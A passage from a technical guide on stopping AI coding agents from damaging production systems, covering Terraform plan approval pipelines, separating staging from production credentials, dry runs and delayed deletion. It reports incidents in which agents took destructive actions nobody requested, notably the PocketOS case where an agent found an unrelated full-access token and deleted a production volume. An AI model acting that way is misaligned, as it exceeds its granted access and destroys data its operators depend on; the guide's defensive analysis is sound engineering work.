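A separate account for the new website would have prevented the loss, as long as the agent had no login for the production account. Even with the wrong state file in its folder, Terraform would have had no permission to delete anything on the course platform. If the same laptop held keys for both accounts, the protection would depend on which key the agent used. Grigorev decided against separate accounts because he works alone and didn't want the extra administration. He did put the new website in its own Terraform project, as the agent had first suggested.

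That project could still have shared the network and saved the $5 to $10. Terraform projects can use data sources to look up resources that another project manages. The new project would then use the network without managing it, so destroying the project would leave the network in place.

### Why an approval expires

Grigorev agreed to a destroy command that he believed would remove duplicates, but by the time it ran, the same command had a different effect. This can also happen without a language model, and on a much larger scale.

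AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure on 19 and 20 October 2025 in DynamoDB, a database service that many companies and much of AWS itself depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans specifying the addresses DynamoDB's names should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently.

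Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. Then events happened in this order:

1. One Enactor passed the check and began updating DynamoDB's names, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached the main name for the Northern Virginia region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it was made, but was now out of date.
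4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deleted plans many generations old. One of these was the plan that the slow Enactor had just put into use.

The main name now pointed to no addresses, and the automation couldn't repair it. Programs couldn't open new connections to DynamoDB through that name until engineers restored the records by hand, more than two and a half hours later. Problems in other AWS services lasted until the following afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide while it fixed the fault.

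The result of a check must remain true until the action is complete. Terraform ensures this for its own record, the state, by comparing the serial when the apply begins and holding a lock until it ends, so that no other apply can change the state. The option `-lock=false` removes that protection, and some kinds of storage don't support locks.

Refusing a plan after any change is safe, but it blocks harmless work. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using sixteen operations such as restarting a job or revoking someone's access. Another program altered the data just before each write, sometimes in ways that didn't matter. A check for any change anywhere blocked all the writes where the change didn't matter. A check on the version of the particular record blocked 80% of them, and a check on only the conditions that made the action safe blocked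 none.

All three checks prevented every unsafe write that the researchers had specified conditions for. But the third check missed all five further hazards that those conditions didn't cover. Terraform's serial check resembles the first kind, applied to one state file at a time. If it rejects too many of a team's plans, the team can split its infrastructure into several state files, which also reduces what a single destroy can delete.

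Zheng and colleagues also compared two ways of recording the version an agent had seen. When the model wrote down the version itself, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because it sometimes wrote a different number from the one it was shown. When the surrounding software recorded the version, none did. The main test used three small models, and larger ones may copy more reliably, but a pipeline can avoid relying on this by recording which plan a person approved without asking the agent.

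An approval should also work only once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the current state, one revision of the plan and a single execution. If someone approves paying an invoice and the vendor is then blocklisted, the approval lapses. The system also compares what actually changed with what the person approved, because a permitted action can have side effects. Grigorev's backups, for example, disappeared with the database, and they probably wouldn't have appeared separately in a list of resources to destroy.

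### A procedure for approving one exact plan

The shop can make the engineer's approval a second-party checkpoint by running Terraform in a pipeline that has its own identity. Most of the steps follow HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation*.

1. *Take the apply away from the agent.* Remove the permission to change production from every key on the developer's laptop, and give it only to the pipeline. The agent must not be able to edit the pipeline or its checks without someone else's approval.
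2. *Let the agent propose edits to the configuration.* The pipeline can run a speculative plan for each edit and return the printed output. This is safer than giving the agent read access to the state file, which may contain passwords.
3. *Make the final plan after code review.* The pipeline runs `terraform plan -input=false -out=tfplan` on the approved code. It stores the file where the agent can't read or replace it, and records the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the file does.
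4. *Have a program check the plan.* It reads the JSON version and holds any plan that contains a deletion.
5. *Show the engineer the plan.* The pipeline prints it with `terraform show`, directly from the saved file. The agent's summary can appear underneath, as an explanation of why it wants the change.
6. *Record what the engineer approved.* The approval names the fingerprint, works once and expires after, say, an hour. The time limit covers facts that Terraform doesn't track, such as the advertisement.
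7. *Apply that file and no other.* The pipeline checks the fingerprint and runs `terraform apply -input=false tfplan`. If Terraform reports that the plan is stale, the process returns to step 3. It must never fall back on `-auto-approve`.
8. *Run another plan afterwards.* It should report no changes. If it does list some, either the apply didn't finish or something else is altering the same resources.

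HashiCorp recommends having only one plan awaiting approval at a time, because applying one invalidates any others made from the same state. That also limits how many plans the engineer has to read. People do reject plans they read, and Claude Code's users do so often.

For step 4, the JSON gives each resource a list of actions. A replacement appears as "delete" followed by "create", so the program has to look inside the list. This command counts every resource that the plan would delete, including replacements:

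```
terraform show -json tfplan |
  jq '[.resource_changes[] | select(.change.actions | index("delete"))] | length'
```

The limit on deletions should be zero, because a limit of ten would let through a plan that deletes only the orders database. A plan that exceeds the limit should get a closer reading rather than being rejected automatically, since some deletions are sensible.

Besides counting deletions, the check should hold plans with far more additions than usual, because Grigorev's first plan had about a hundred additions and may have contained no deletions. A change in place can also be dangerous, for example if it opens a database to the whole internet. *TerraProbe* (2026), which looks at faulty AI-written repairs to Terraform code, recommends examining the JSON plan for every repair that affects access permissions or networks, and rejecting any repair that can't produce a plan.

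Someone working alone is both the engineer and the developer, and Grigorev considers it overkill to send a change through a pipeline and then approve it himself. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads each plan and runs the commands himself, which gives him time to cancel but no second opinion.

### A plan with 41 deletions

Suppose the shop now wants customers to be able to attach a picture to a gift message. The developer asks the agent to add storage for the pictures, enlarge the database server again and tidy up the Terraform files. The agent reports that it has added picture storage, resized the orders database and organised the configuration into folders. All of this is true. The plan ends with this line:

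```
Plan: 3 to add, 1 to change, 41 to destroy.
```

The pipeline holds the plan, and the engineer goes through it:

| Resources | Add | Change | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture storage and its access rule | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Server for the nightly stock report (replacement) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Orders database server | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns service: 1 database, 1 store of customers' photos, 6 servers, 12 firewall rules, 20 alarms | 0 | 0 | 40 |
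| Total | 3 | 1 | 41 |

While tidying up, the agent moved the returns service's files into a subfolder. Terraform reads the configuration in its working folder and only looks in subfolders that the configuration refers to, so it no longer found the service there. The service was still in the state file, so Terraform proposed to destroy it, though nobody had asked for that. A colleague reviewing the code would have seen files move with no change to their contents.

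The engineer looks first at the returns database and the customers' photos, which the shop couldn't rebuild. It could recreate the servers, firewall rules and alarms from the configuration. A `prevent_destroy` line on the database wouldn't have helped, because the line would have moved to the subfolder with the rest of the configuration. AWS's deletion protection would have saved the database, but Terraform runs up to ten operations at once by default and could have deleted the photos and several servers before AWS refused to delete the database.

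She rejects the plan, and the agent moves the files back. The next plan has 3 additions, 1 change and 1 deletion. The pipeline holds it again, because the limit on deletions is zero. This time the plan deletes only the old stock-report server, which stores nothing and doesn't run until midnight. She approves that plan file at four o'clock, and the pipeline applies it.

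## Keeping agents that work in staging out of production

The shop's engineer reads the plans that the pipeline holds for her, but nobody reviews what the agent does in staging, because staging exists so that people can try things without asking for approval. Skipping review there is safe only if nothing the agent does in staging can affect production. PocketOS, the company that lost its production database to an agent in April 2026, didn't have that separation.

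### What separates staging from production

Companies keep the two systems apart with some mixture of accounts, networks, credentials and names.

If staging and production have separate cloud accounts, the provider treats them much like two different customers, so a staging login can't access production unless somebody grants it permission. Separate networks keep a staging machine from connecting to the production database, even with the right password. But they usually don't block requests to the provider's API, which programs use to create and delete servers and disks, because anyone with a valid key can use it over the internet.

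With separate credentials, the staging password doesn't open the production database, but this helps only if the agent can't also find the production password. Names such as `orders-staging` and `orders-prod` help a reader who notices them, but they don't block access, and many commands identify a disk or database by a string of random characters instead of a name.

Where staging and production were poorly separated, people often compensated by knowing which was which. The shop's developer keeps production in a terminal window with a red background and hesitates before pressing Enter there. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab argues that people know staging and production mean different things even when an API treats them the same, but that agents often don't know this. He works for Railway, the company that hosted the deleted database.

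People also run commands on the wrong system. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, describes how someone who means to stop an idle cluster of machines can stop a live one because of a typo in the name, the wrong command in the clipboard, or the wrong terminal window. DevOpsDays' *Terminal Velocity* quotes the code-hosting company GitLab on how it lost customer data in 2017, when an engineer wiped a database directory, thinking it was on the secondary server.

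The problem persists with newer models. Antipov reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for the test one and destroyed it (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Backups saved only part of the data.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, described how an AI agent deleted the company's production data in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab's reply for Railway confirms the main events. Crane says the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which matches the date of 24 April 2026 on the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page.

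The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in staging, it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (Railway's term for a disk that stores an application's data), though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a token for Railway's API, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent then sent one request containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. The request didn't specify an environment. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the production data was gone nine seconds later.

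When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID. Like the Replit agent's account, this is weak evidence of the cause, but it fits how Railway organises storage. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is that volume in one environment, and the delete request applies to the whole volume.

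The backups disappeared from PocketOS's dashboard as well. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The most recent backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

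More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but it later did. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April, in which he said Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, and the customer got everything back. The agent's request had also marked the ordinary backups as deleted, so they looked lost to anyone using the dashboard. Like Grigorev with his AWS snapshot, Crane depended on a copy that only his provider could see.

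### What Railway changed

Railway already had a safeguard against this. When a person deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and the person could undo the deletion in the meantime. The API call that the agent used destroyed the data immediately. After reading Crane's post, a customer, sungkhum, started the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Railway replied there that dashboard deletions had been taking a different route that included a grace period.

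The difference made some sense when only ordinary programs called the API. A person clicking buttons might click the wrong one, whereas the author of a script had presumably decided in advance what it should delete. An agent uses the interface meant for scripts but decides what to request as it runs.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Railway delays the deletion of the backups too. These changes would very probably have saved PocketOS's data, since Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway also promised to make it clearer how much access each kind of token gives.

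### Who was responsible

Crane blamed the incident on Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. He left the model's share of the blame for a later post.

The case against the agent is that it did something destructive that nobody had requested, with a credential that nobody had given it for the task, when it could have stopped and asked. It also had rules, though the one it quoted afterwards was about destructive commands in git, the tool that stores versions of code, and a request to Railway isn't a git command. Blaming software achieves little by itself, but Anthropic trains the model and can make such behaviour rarer. Anthropic's best defence is that no developer can promise a model that never misjudges a situation, so whoever connects one to a live system has to plan for mistakes.

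PocketOS had left a token with full access to its Railway account where an agent could read it, and it had no recent backup that it could restore without Railway's help. A user in the forum thread thought that anyone who didn't leave such a token within an agent's reach would be fine. Crane replies that Railway gave no warning when he created the token, and that he would never have stored it had he known what it could do. Abdelwahab largely concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed.

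Cursor supplied the software that ran the command. Crane says that Cursor advertised guardrails to stop commands that could destroy production environments. The request contained the word `volumeDelete`, so even a crude filter could have held it for approval, but no editor can recognise every dangerous request to every company's API. Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. If he had turned that setting off, he bears more of the responsibility. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when the data was recovered.

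Crane reports that the chief executive of Railway first responded, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Railway argues that the request carried a valid token and that customers' pipelines rely on the API to carry out authorised requests. That is a good reason to accept the request but a poor reason to delete the data immediately, because Railway already considered the same deletion dangerous enough to delay when a person requested it.

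All four factors contributed, but denying the token access to production or delaying deletions is a more dependable fix than better training or a better command filter.

### Which token would have prevented the deletion

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that each was effectively "root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab answered that Railway had four levels of access and that PocketOS's token was at the broadest. Railway's *Public API* and Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* describe the levels as they now stand:

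| Credential | What it can reach | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | No. This is the kind the agent found |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Only if production was in another workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes, if made for staging. Perhaps not, if made for production |
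| OAuth (access that a user grants to an app in the browser) | The workspaces or projects the user selects, at viewer, member or, for workspaces, admin level | Yes, if the user left out the production project, and probably with viewer access |

Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. So the right choice for an agent in staging was a project token for the staging environment.

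That wouldn't have solved the problem of the token PocketOS had made for its domains. A web domain normally points at production, so even a narrow token for changing domains would probably have been a production token. Railway describes project tokens as limited to one environment but doesn't mention limiting them to particular operations, such as changing domains. Even the narrowest token available might therefore have let the agent delete the volume. PocketOS needed to keep the domain token somewhere the agent couldn't read it.

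Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited by environment, but he had a point that they couldn't be limited by operation. In August 2026, dimau, a customer worried about agents in production, asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* and learned that Railway had none. The accepted answer recommended Railway's MCP server and an instruction for the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but PocketOS had also given its agent rules.

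Railway's OAuth viewer level comes closest to read-only access. But users grant access to whole projects, and one project can contain both staging and production. An agent with member access to such a project may be able to change both, which is a good reason to put them in separate projects.

### A procedure for separating the agent from production

The following steps assume that the agent does its work in staging and that changes reach production through the pipeline.

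1. *Give production its own account.* Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommend testing in a separate environment with its own credentials, so that a mistake in a test can't overwrite production data. The shop should check that no staging login also works in production, including logins that programs use.

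2. *Give the agent its own identity.* The shop creates a login for the agent with rights only in staging. The logs then show whether the developer or the agent did something, and the shop can cancel the agent's access without locking her out. The agent also can't approve a change in her name.

Sometimes an agent has to act for a particular user, for example to answer questions about data that only she may see. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a way to limit such an agent's permissions in the company's data-storage service. The agent can do only what both the user's role and the limit allow. If her role lets her read and delete sales records but the limit permits only reading, the agent can only read them, though she can still delete them herself. The limit applies only while an agent is active, so it might not cover an agent that finds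 her password and connects as an ordinary program would.

3. *Issue credentials for one task and a short time.* A login for adding the gift-message column in staging needs access to one database for an afternoon. Railway, in its instructions for agents, says that OAuth access tokens expire after an hour. An app can also ask for a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. If the agent can read the refresh token, the one-hour limit offers little protection. Nor would any expiry have stopped a nine-second deletion with a valid token. Its value is that an old token in a forgotten file no longer works.

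4. *Move production secrets out of reach.* Run the agent in a container or on a separate machine that holds the project's files and its staging login, and nothing else from the developer's laptop. Replace every production credential that the agent could have read before. Keep the new ones in a store that only the pipeline can open.

The hosting service may also store secrets. Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, which hides its settings and logs from ordinary members. Those members can still trigger a deployment to that environment by pushing code to the shared repository, so the shop would still need code review.

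5. *Give the agent copies if it needs realistic data.* Barrett and colleagues suggest data with the personal details removed. A copy of last week's orders without names or addresses lets the agent test a slow migration and gives it no reason to look for the production password.

6. *Test both what works and what fails.* Repeat the inventory's test that production refuses the agent, and also run the tasks it should be able to do in staging. Barrett and colleagues recommend running such tests before a change to permissions takes effect. If the agent can't do its ordinary work, somebody will soon give it a broader login.

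7. *Set up break-glass access for people.* Break-glass access is emergency access that skips the normal route, and people review each use afterwards. The shop needs it for the night when production is down and the pipeline is broken. The login should be somewhere no agent can read, alert the rest of the team when someone uses it, and expire within hours.

Barrett and colleagues add that a team should test its emergency access regularly so that it works when needed. They also describe reviewing the past week's uses at a team meeting. If the shop's engineer keeps using emergency access to restart the same stuck process, the pipeline probably needs a restart button. Without such reviews, emergency access can become routine, and sooner or later someone will give it to an agent.

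### Google's Zero Touch Prod

Google was trying to keep people from changing production directly years before coding agents could reach it. Czapiński and Wolafka presented the design, Zero Touch Prod, at SREcon in October 2019. It allows a change to production only if automation makes it, software checks it beforehand, or a person makes it through a break-glass mechanism that leaves a record.

A calculation in the talk shows why Google wanted this. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.4%, with 14 engineers and above 75% with 1,400. The 0.1% is only an assumption, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. If each unsupervised session carried that risk independently, the chance of a major outage would pass 75% after 1,400 sessions, which a small team could run in a few weeks.

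For commands that people still need to run, Google built safe proxies, programs that stand between an engineer and the servers. Another chapter of *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes one called Tool Proxy. An engineer who wants to stop a job in production sends the command to the proxy, which records it and checks whether the engineer belongs to a group that may run it. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for someone from a second group to approve it before running it and returning the output. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies, so engineers can't normally bypass the proxy.

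Czapiński and Wolafka also describe a safety check that prevents anyone from stopping a service while it is configured to receive users' traffic. The check partly replaces a person's knowledge of which system is live. Because it uses the system's state, it works even if the system's name is misleading or the caller is mistaken. A host could protect storage the same way by holding any request to delete a volume that a running service is using, which is close to what Crane asked of Railway.

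Google estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Its engineers classified a sample of incident reports and extrapolated to the rest. Google was assessing its own system, and the estimate concerns people's mistakes rather than agents'. The engineers also judged that, at Google's scale, the savings well exceeded the cost.

In a description last updated in June 2024, Google says that where its strictest rules apply, engineers no longer have permanent membership in the roles that control production. They request temporary membership for a stated reason, another person approves it, and it usually lasts less than a day. For the most critical services, even emergency access needs a second person. The exception is a lockout, when the access system has failed. Google keeps the keys for that case offline on tamper-resistant hardware.

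A shop should put an agent behind the same barriers as an engineer at a terminal, even though the agent might seem to qualify as automation under these rules. Czapiński and Wolafka prefer automation because a team has to fix a mistake in it only once, while people join and leave. An agent is more like the engineer in this respect. It writes new commands for each task, so correcting one doesn't prevent a different mistake tomorrow.

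### What a small team can afford

Google lists the drawbacks of its proxies. They need maintenance, and if a proxy fails, nobody can work through it, so Google runs several copies. Someone has to write the rules about who may run what, and can get them wrong. Engineers who are used to connecting directly may resist. A company with thousands of engineers can share this burden, while at the shop it would all fall on one or two people who also have to keep orders flowing.

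McCarthy (2024), in *The Path to Zero Touch Production*, sets out five stages of access to production. Outside sensitive industries, he expects everyone to have administrator access until a company has 10 to 20 engineers. More limited roles should follow by about 50 engineers, and temporary access by about 500. He considers the last stage, Zero Touch Prod, a good long-term aim but rarely the best return on security spending.

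His thresholds count engineers, so they may be too relaxed for a team that runs agents. If four engineers let thirty agents use their logins, far more happens in production than if the four worked alone. The team can fix this without building a proxy. Its pipeline already provides an automated route to production, and a second account requires some duplicated set-up and a few more logins to manage. Barrett and colleagues likewise suggest separating environments and credentials before building anything elaborate.

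Requiring a second person for emergencies is harder. Czapiński and Wolafka assume 14 people for a healthy on-call rotation, with two on call at a time. The shop has one engineer and one developer, and if the database fails at three in the morning, the developer may be asleep with her phone off. The engineer should be able to use the break-glass login alone if it alerts the developer at once and they both review the record the next day. No agent should have that option, even when it is responding to the alert.

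## Making dry runs and deletions safe when nobody pauses

The shop's developer did a dry run of her migration against production and read the output before running it for real. An agent can do the same dry run and then run the real command regardless of the output. A dry run protects a system only if someone or something compares the output with what the team intended and stops the real run when the two differ. The output also has to show enough of what the real command would do, and dry runs vary a lot in how much they show.

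### What a dry run leaves out

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, has two kinds of dry run. With `--dry-run=client`, its command-line tool prints what it would send to the server without sending it, so none of the server's checks run. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) gives the example of names for custom types of resource, which only the server validates, so a bad name passes the local dry run and fails later.

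With `--dry-run=server`, `kubectl` sends the request to the server, which processes it like a real one but doesn't store the result. The server fills in default values, merges the change with the existing object, runs any checks the company has added, and returns the object it would have stored. The `kubectl diff` command shows how that object differs from the live one. Pipelines should specify `--dry-run=server` because a plain `--dry-run` has traditionally meant the local mode, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018).

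Even the server's dry run has gaps. According to the Kubernetes documentation, generated values, such as random names and network addresses, will probably differ in the real run, so a program comparing the two should ignore them. Some of a company's own checks may also have side effects, such as writing to an outside system. The server rejects a dry run that would trigger such a check, unless the check's author has declared it safe for dry runs. This is a sensible default because an error is better than a successful result that leaves out a check.

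The dry run also can't show work that starts after the server stores the change. When someone deletes an object, Kubernetes may first mark it for deletion, and other programs then begin their clean-up in any order. If one of those programs deletes a disk, that deletion won't appear in the dry run's output.

The data can also change between the dry run and the real run. Kubernetes lets a caller specify which version of an object it read, and rejects the update if the object has changed since, much as Terraform rejects a stale plan. An ordinary database delete command lacks this check, so it deletes every row that meets its condition when it runs, including any added after the dry run.

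Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change, so an agent that can test a deletion can also carry it out by omitting the dry-run option.

### Google's rule for interfaces that agents use

In their paper on AI in Google's operations, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every system or API meant for agents to support a `dry_run=true` mode, so that the agent, the safety software around it and any human reviewer can "accurately predict" an action's result and blast radius before anything in production changes. "Accurately" is optimistic, because even a good dry run has gaps.

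Google's agents send requests for changes to a separate program, which does its own dry run before making them. An agent therefore can't skip the dry run or misreport its output.

Google can add a dry run to its own tools, but the shop mostly uses other people's. When a command has no dry run, the shop can sometimes run it for real on a copy. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that does this for an agent's shell commands. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A separate AI model compares that record with the user's request. If the model approves, the system keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot.

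In one case the user had asked for a database migration, and the migration command also dropped three tables. Nothing in the command's text showed this, but the database file shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool would destroy a file, each paired with a version in which the tool was harmless. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the system wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. When the model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, without running anything, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Few teams would leave a safeguard like that switched on, so asking an agent to predict what a command will do is no substitute for a dry run.

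The method covers only what happens inside the container. It can test a migration on a local copy of the database, but not a request to a cloud provider to delete the real one.

### Atlassian's deletion of 883 customer sites

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. In 2021 it built the functions of a separate app, Insight, into one of its Jira products and then wanted to remove the old app from customers' sites. A site holds everything a customer has with Atlassian, including products, users and permissions. The removal involved no AI, and Atlassian (2022) later published an unusually detailed review of it.

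Engineers already had a script for deleting the app. The team that requested the deletion supplied the identifiers of the sites the apps were on instead of the identifiers of the apps themselves. The deletion API accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted the matching app or site, with no warning about which it was about to delete.

The change went through several checkpoints:

- Peer reviewers looked at which API call the script made and how it made it. They didn't check what the identifiers referred to.
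- Engineers tested the script in staging, but the identifiers didn't exist there, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake.
- They ran it in production on 30 sites first, and it worked perfectly. Those identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding and really did belong to the app.

The script had a second fault. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* quotes the company's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, on the script's two modes. One marked items for deletion but let Atlassian recover them, and the other deleted them permanently. The engineers ran the script in the wrong mode with the wrong list.

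The script ran from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC on 5 April 2022 and deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, one after another. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a normal workflow. The first customer complained at 07:46. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then, and stopping it then would have saved more than 500. Atlassian connected the complaint to the script at 08:53.

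Atlassian had backups and regularly used them to restore one or two customers at a time, but it had never automated restoring hundreds of sites into databases that other customers were still using. Its first method created a new site for each lost one and took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. The second reused the old identifiers and took about 12 hours per site. The last customers got their sites back on 18 April, and customers lost at most five minutes of data. The script had also deleted contact details, and the support form required the address of an existing site, so many customers couldn't report the problem in the usual way.

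A dry run might well have prevented all this if its output had named the kind of thing each identifier referred to, and a program or a person had noticed "site" where the request said "app". Better still, the API could require the caller to state the kind and reject any identifier that doesn't match. Counting the deletions wouldn't have exposed the error, because 883 identifiers would have produced the expected 883 deletions. The run on 30 sites was falsely reassuring because it tested the script with a different list, and the error was in the list used for the full run.

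### Replacing a pause before with a delay after

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites and promised to make soft deletes universal. A soft delete hides data right away but destroys it only after a delay, during which someone can restore the data. The company also promised to try each new deletion on its own sites first, then on customers' sites in stages, and to test restoring the data before any run in production.

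Atlassian reported in two later updates that it had let only services with a business need keep the ability to delete sites and products. It then announced an upcoming control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. Users wouldn't be able to open the site during that time, but its administrators would see a notice and could ask for it back. The teams also planned to practise recovering from a mass deletion, using made-up sites.

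With that control, the customers affected in April would still have lost access, but Atlassian could probably have lifted the suspensions the same day and kept every identifier.

In one respect, a delay after a deletion works better than a pause before it. A reviewer has to predict what the deletion will do, but the people who depend on the data find out within minutes that it has gone and can report it while there is still time to cancel. The customer who complained at 07:46 knew something the script's reviewers did not. The delay also takes no attention when nothing is wrong, which matters if an agent makes many deletions a day.

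Delayed deletion protects data only under certain conditions. The data has to disappear from use immediately, or nobody will miss it. As with any delay, someone other than the agent has to hear about the deletion in time, and the agent must not be able to bypass the delay, in this case by deleting permanently. The delay also has to be longer than the longest time people are likely to take to notice the loss. With Railway's 48 hours, a deletion on Friday evening becomes final on Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone is back at work.

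The decision to undo shouldn't rest with the agent either. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it reverse the changes. The agent never reversed anything in 36 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) introduced YoloFS with a step in which a user reviews the accumulated changes before they become permanent. That review would be the better safeguard if someone reads the changes.

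### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. The examples here are the shop's:

| Class | What it takes to recover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Counting last week's orders |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved copy | Editing a private draft |
| Compensable | A further action, at a known cost, that gets to an acceptable result | Refunding a duplicate charge |
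| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access |
| Irreversible | Nothing would do it | Emailing every customer |

An action counts as restorable only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log that records what changed may meet the first condition but not the other two.

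The classes are more useful for starting a discussion than settling one. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI help, and Sufi then rated a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft labels and 67 were stricter. People disagree, for example, about whether a notification counts as an outsider seeing the change.

Their experiments also show that an undo can cause damage. After an agent and then a colleague edited a file, the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit, which erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. Merging the versions kept the colleague's edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both had edited the same line. In a database, dropping a table that an agent had created by mistake also deleted a row that someone had since added. A safe undo reverses only what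 the mistaken action changed, and stops if anyone has changed it since.

Agents need a check before they send emails, take payments or post anything that could expose a secret, because a delay afterwards doesn't help. The shop can hold outgoing emails in a queue for ten minutes, but it can't take them back once they go out. It can refund a mistaken payment, but the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. If an agent posts a password publicly, the shop has to replace the password even if it deletes the post, because someone may already have seen it.

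Other actions can't wait. If someone has stolen a key to the shop's cloud account, cancelling it in half an hour is far worse than cancelling it now. The shop should prepare a way to recover from the cancellation, such as a spare key, before an emergency.

Agents can rarely undo their own actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments or deletions is even rarer. For now, teams should expect to build an undo mechanism into the database or storage that the agent acts on.

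### What delayed deletion costs

The extra storage is the amount deleted per day multiplied by the length of the window in days. If the shop deletes 50 GB of old product pictures a day and keeps them for 30 days, it pays to store 1.5 TB of unused pictures. A shop can afford that, but a company that deletes terabytes of logs every day may want a shorter window for logs than for customer records.

A long undo window may be hard to justify when a customer asks a company to erase their data, because the customer usually has a legal right to more than having it hidden. Viswanath said that Atlassian's script could delete permanently because compliance sometimes required it, according to TechRadar. But the same script also handled recoverable deletions, so one wrong setting was enough to make a deletion permanent. Permanent deletion should be a separate program with its own login, and except for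 legal requests, it should accept only data that has already been through the undo window.

Retries cause problems that are easier to overlook. Soft-deleted files still take up space, so an agent that deletes files to clear a full disk will find it just as full and may delete more. Atlassian's release notes (2023) described a worse problem. Customers could restore a deleted sandbox, a trial copy of their system, for 30 days, but creating a new sandbox from the same production environment immediately destroyed the deleted one. An agent that deletes a broken sandbox and builds a replacement would end the undo window within minutes, without issuing a second delete.

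The reply to a soft delete should therefore include the fact that the data is hidden, when it will be permanently deleted, and when the space will be freed. Repeating the request should return the same reply and change nothing. If creating something new would destroy the hidden copy, the system should refuse until a person agrees.

### A clean-up that matches 1.2 million orders

Clean-up jobs are risky because a small mistake in the condition that selects what to delete can make it match almost anything. According to The Stack, a supplier's update to a script for deleting old log files wiped 77 terabytes of research data from a Japanese university's supercomputer in December 2021.

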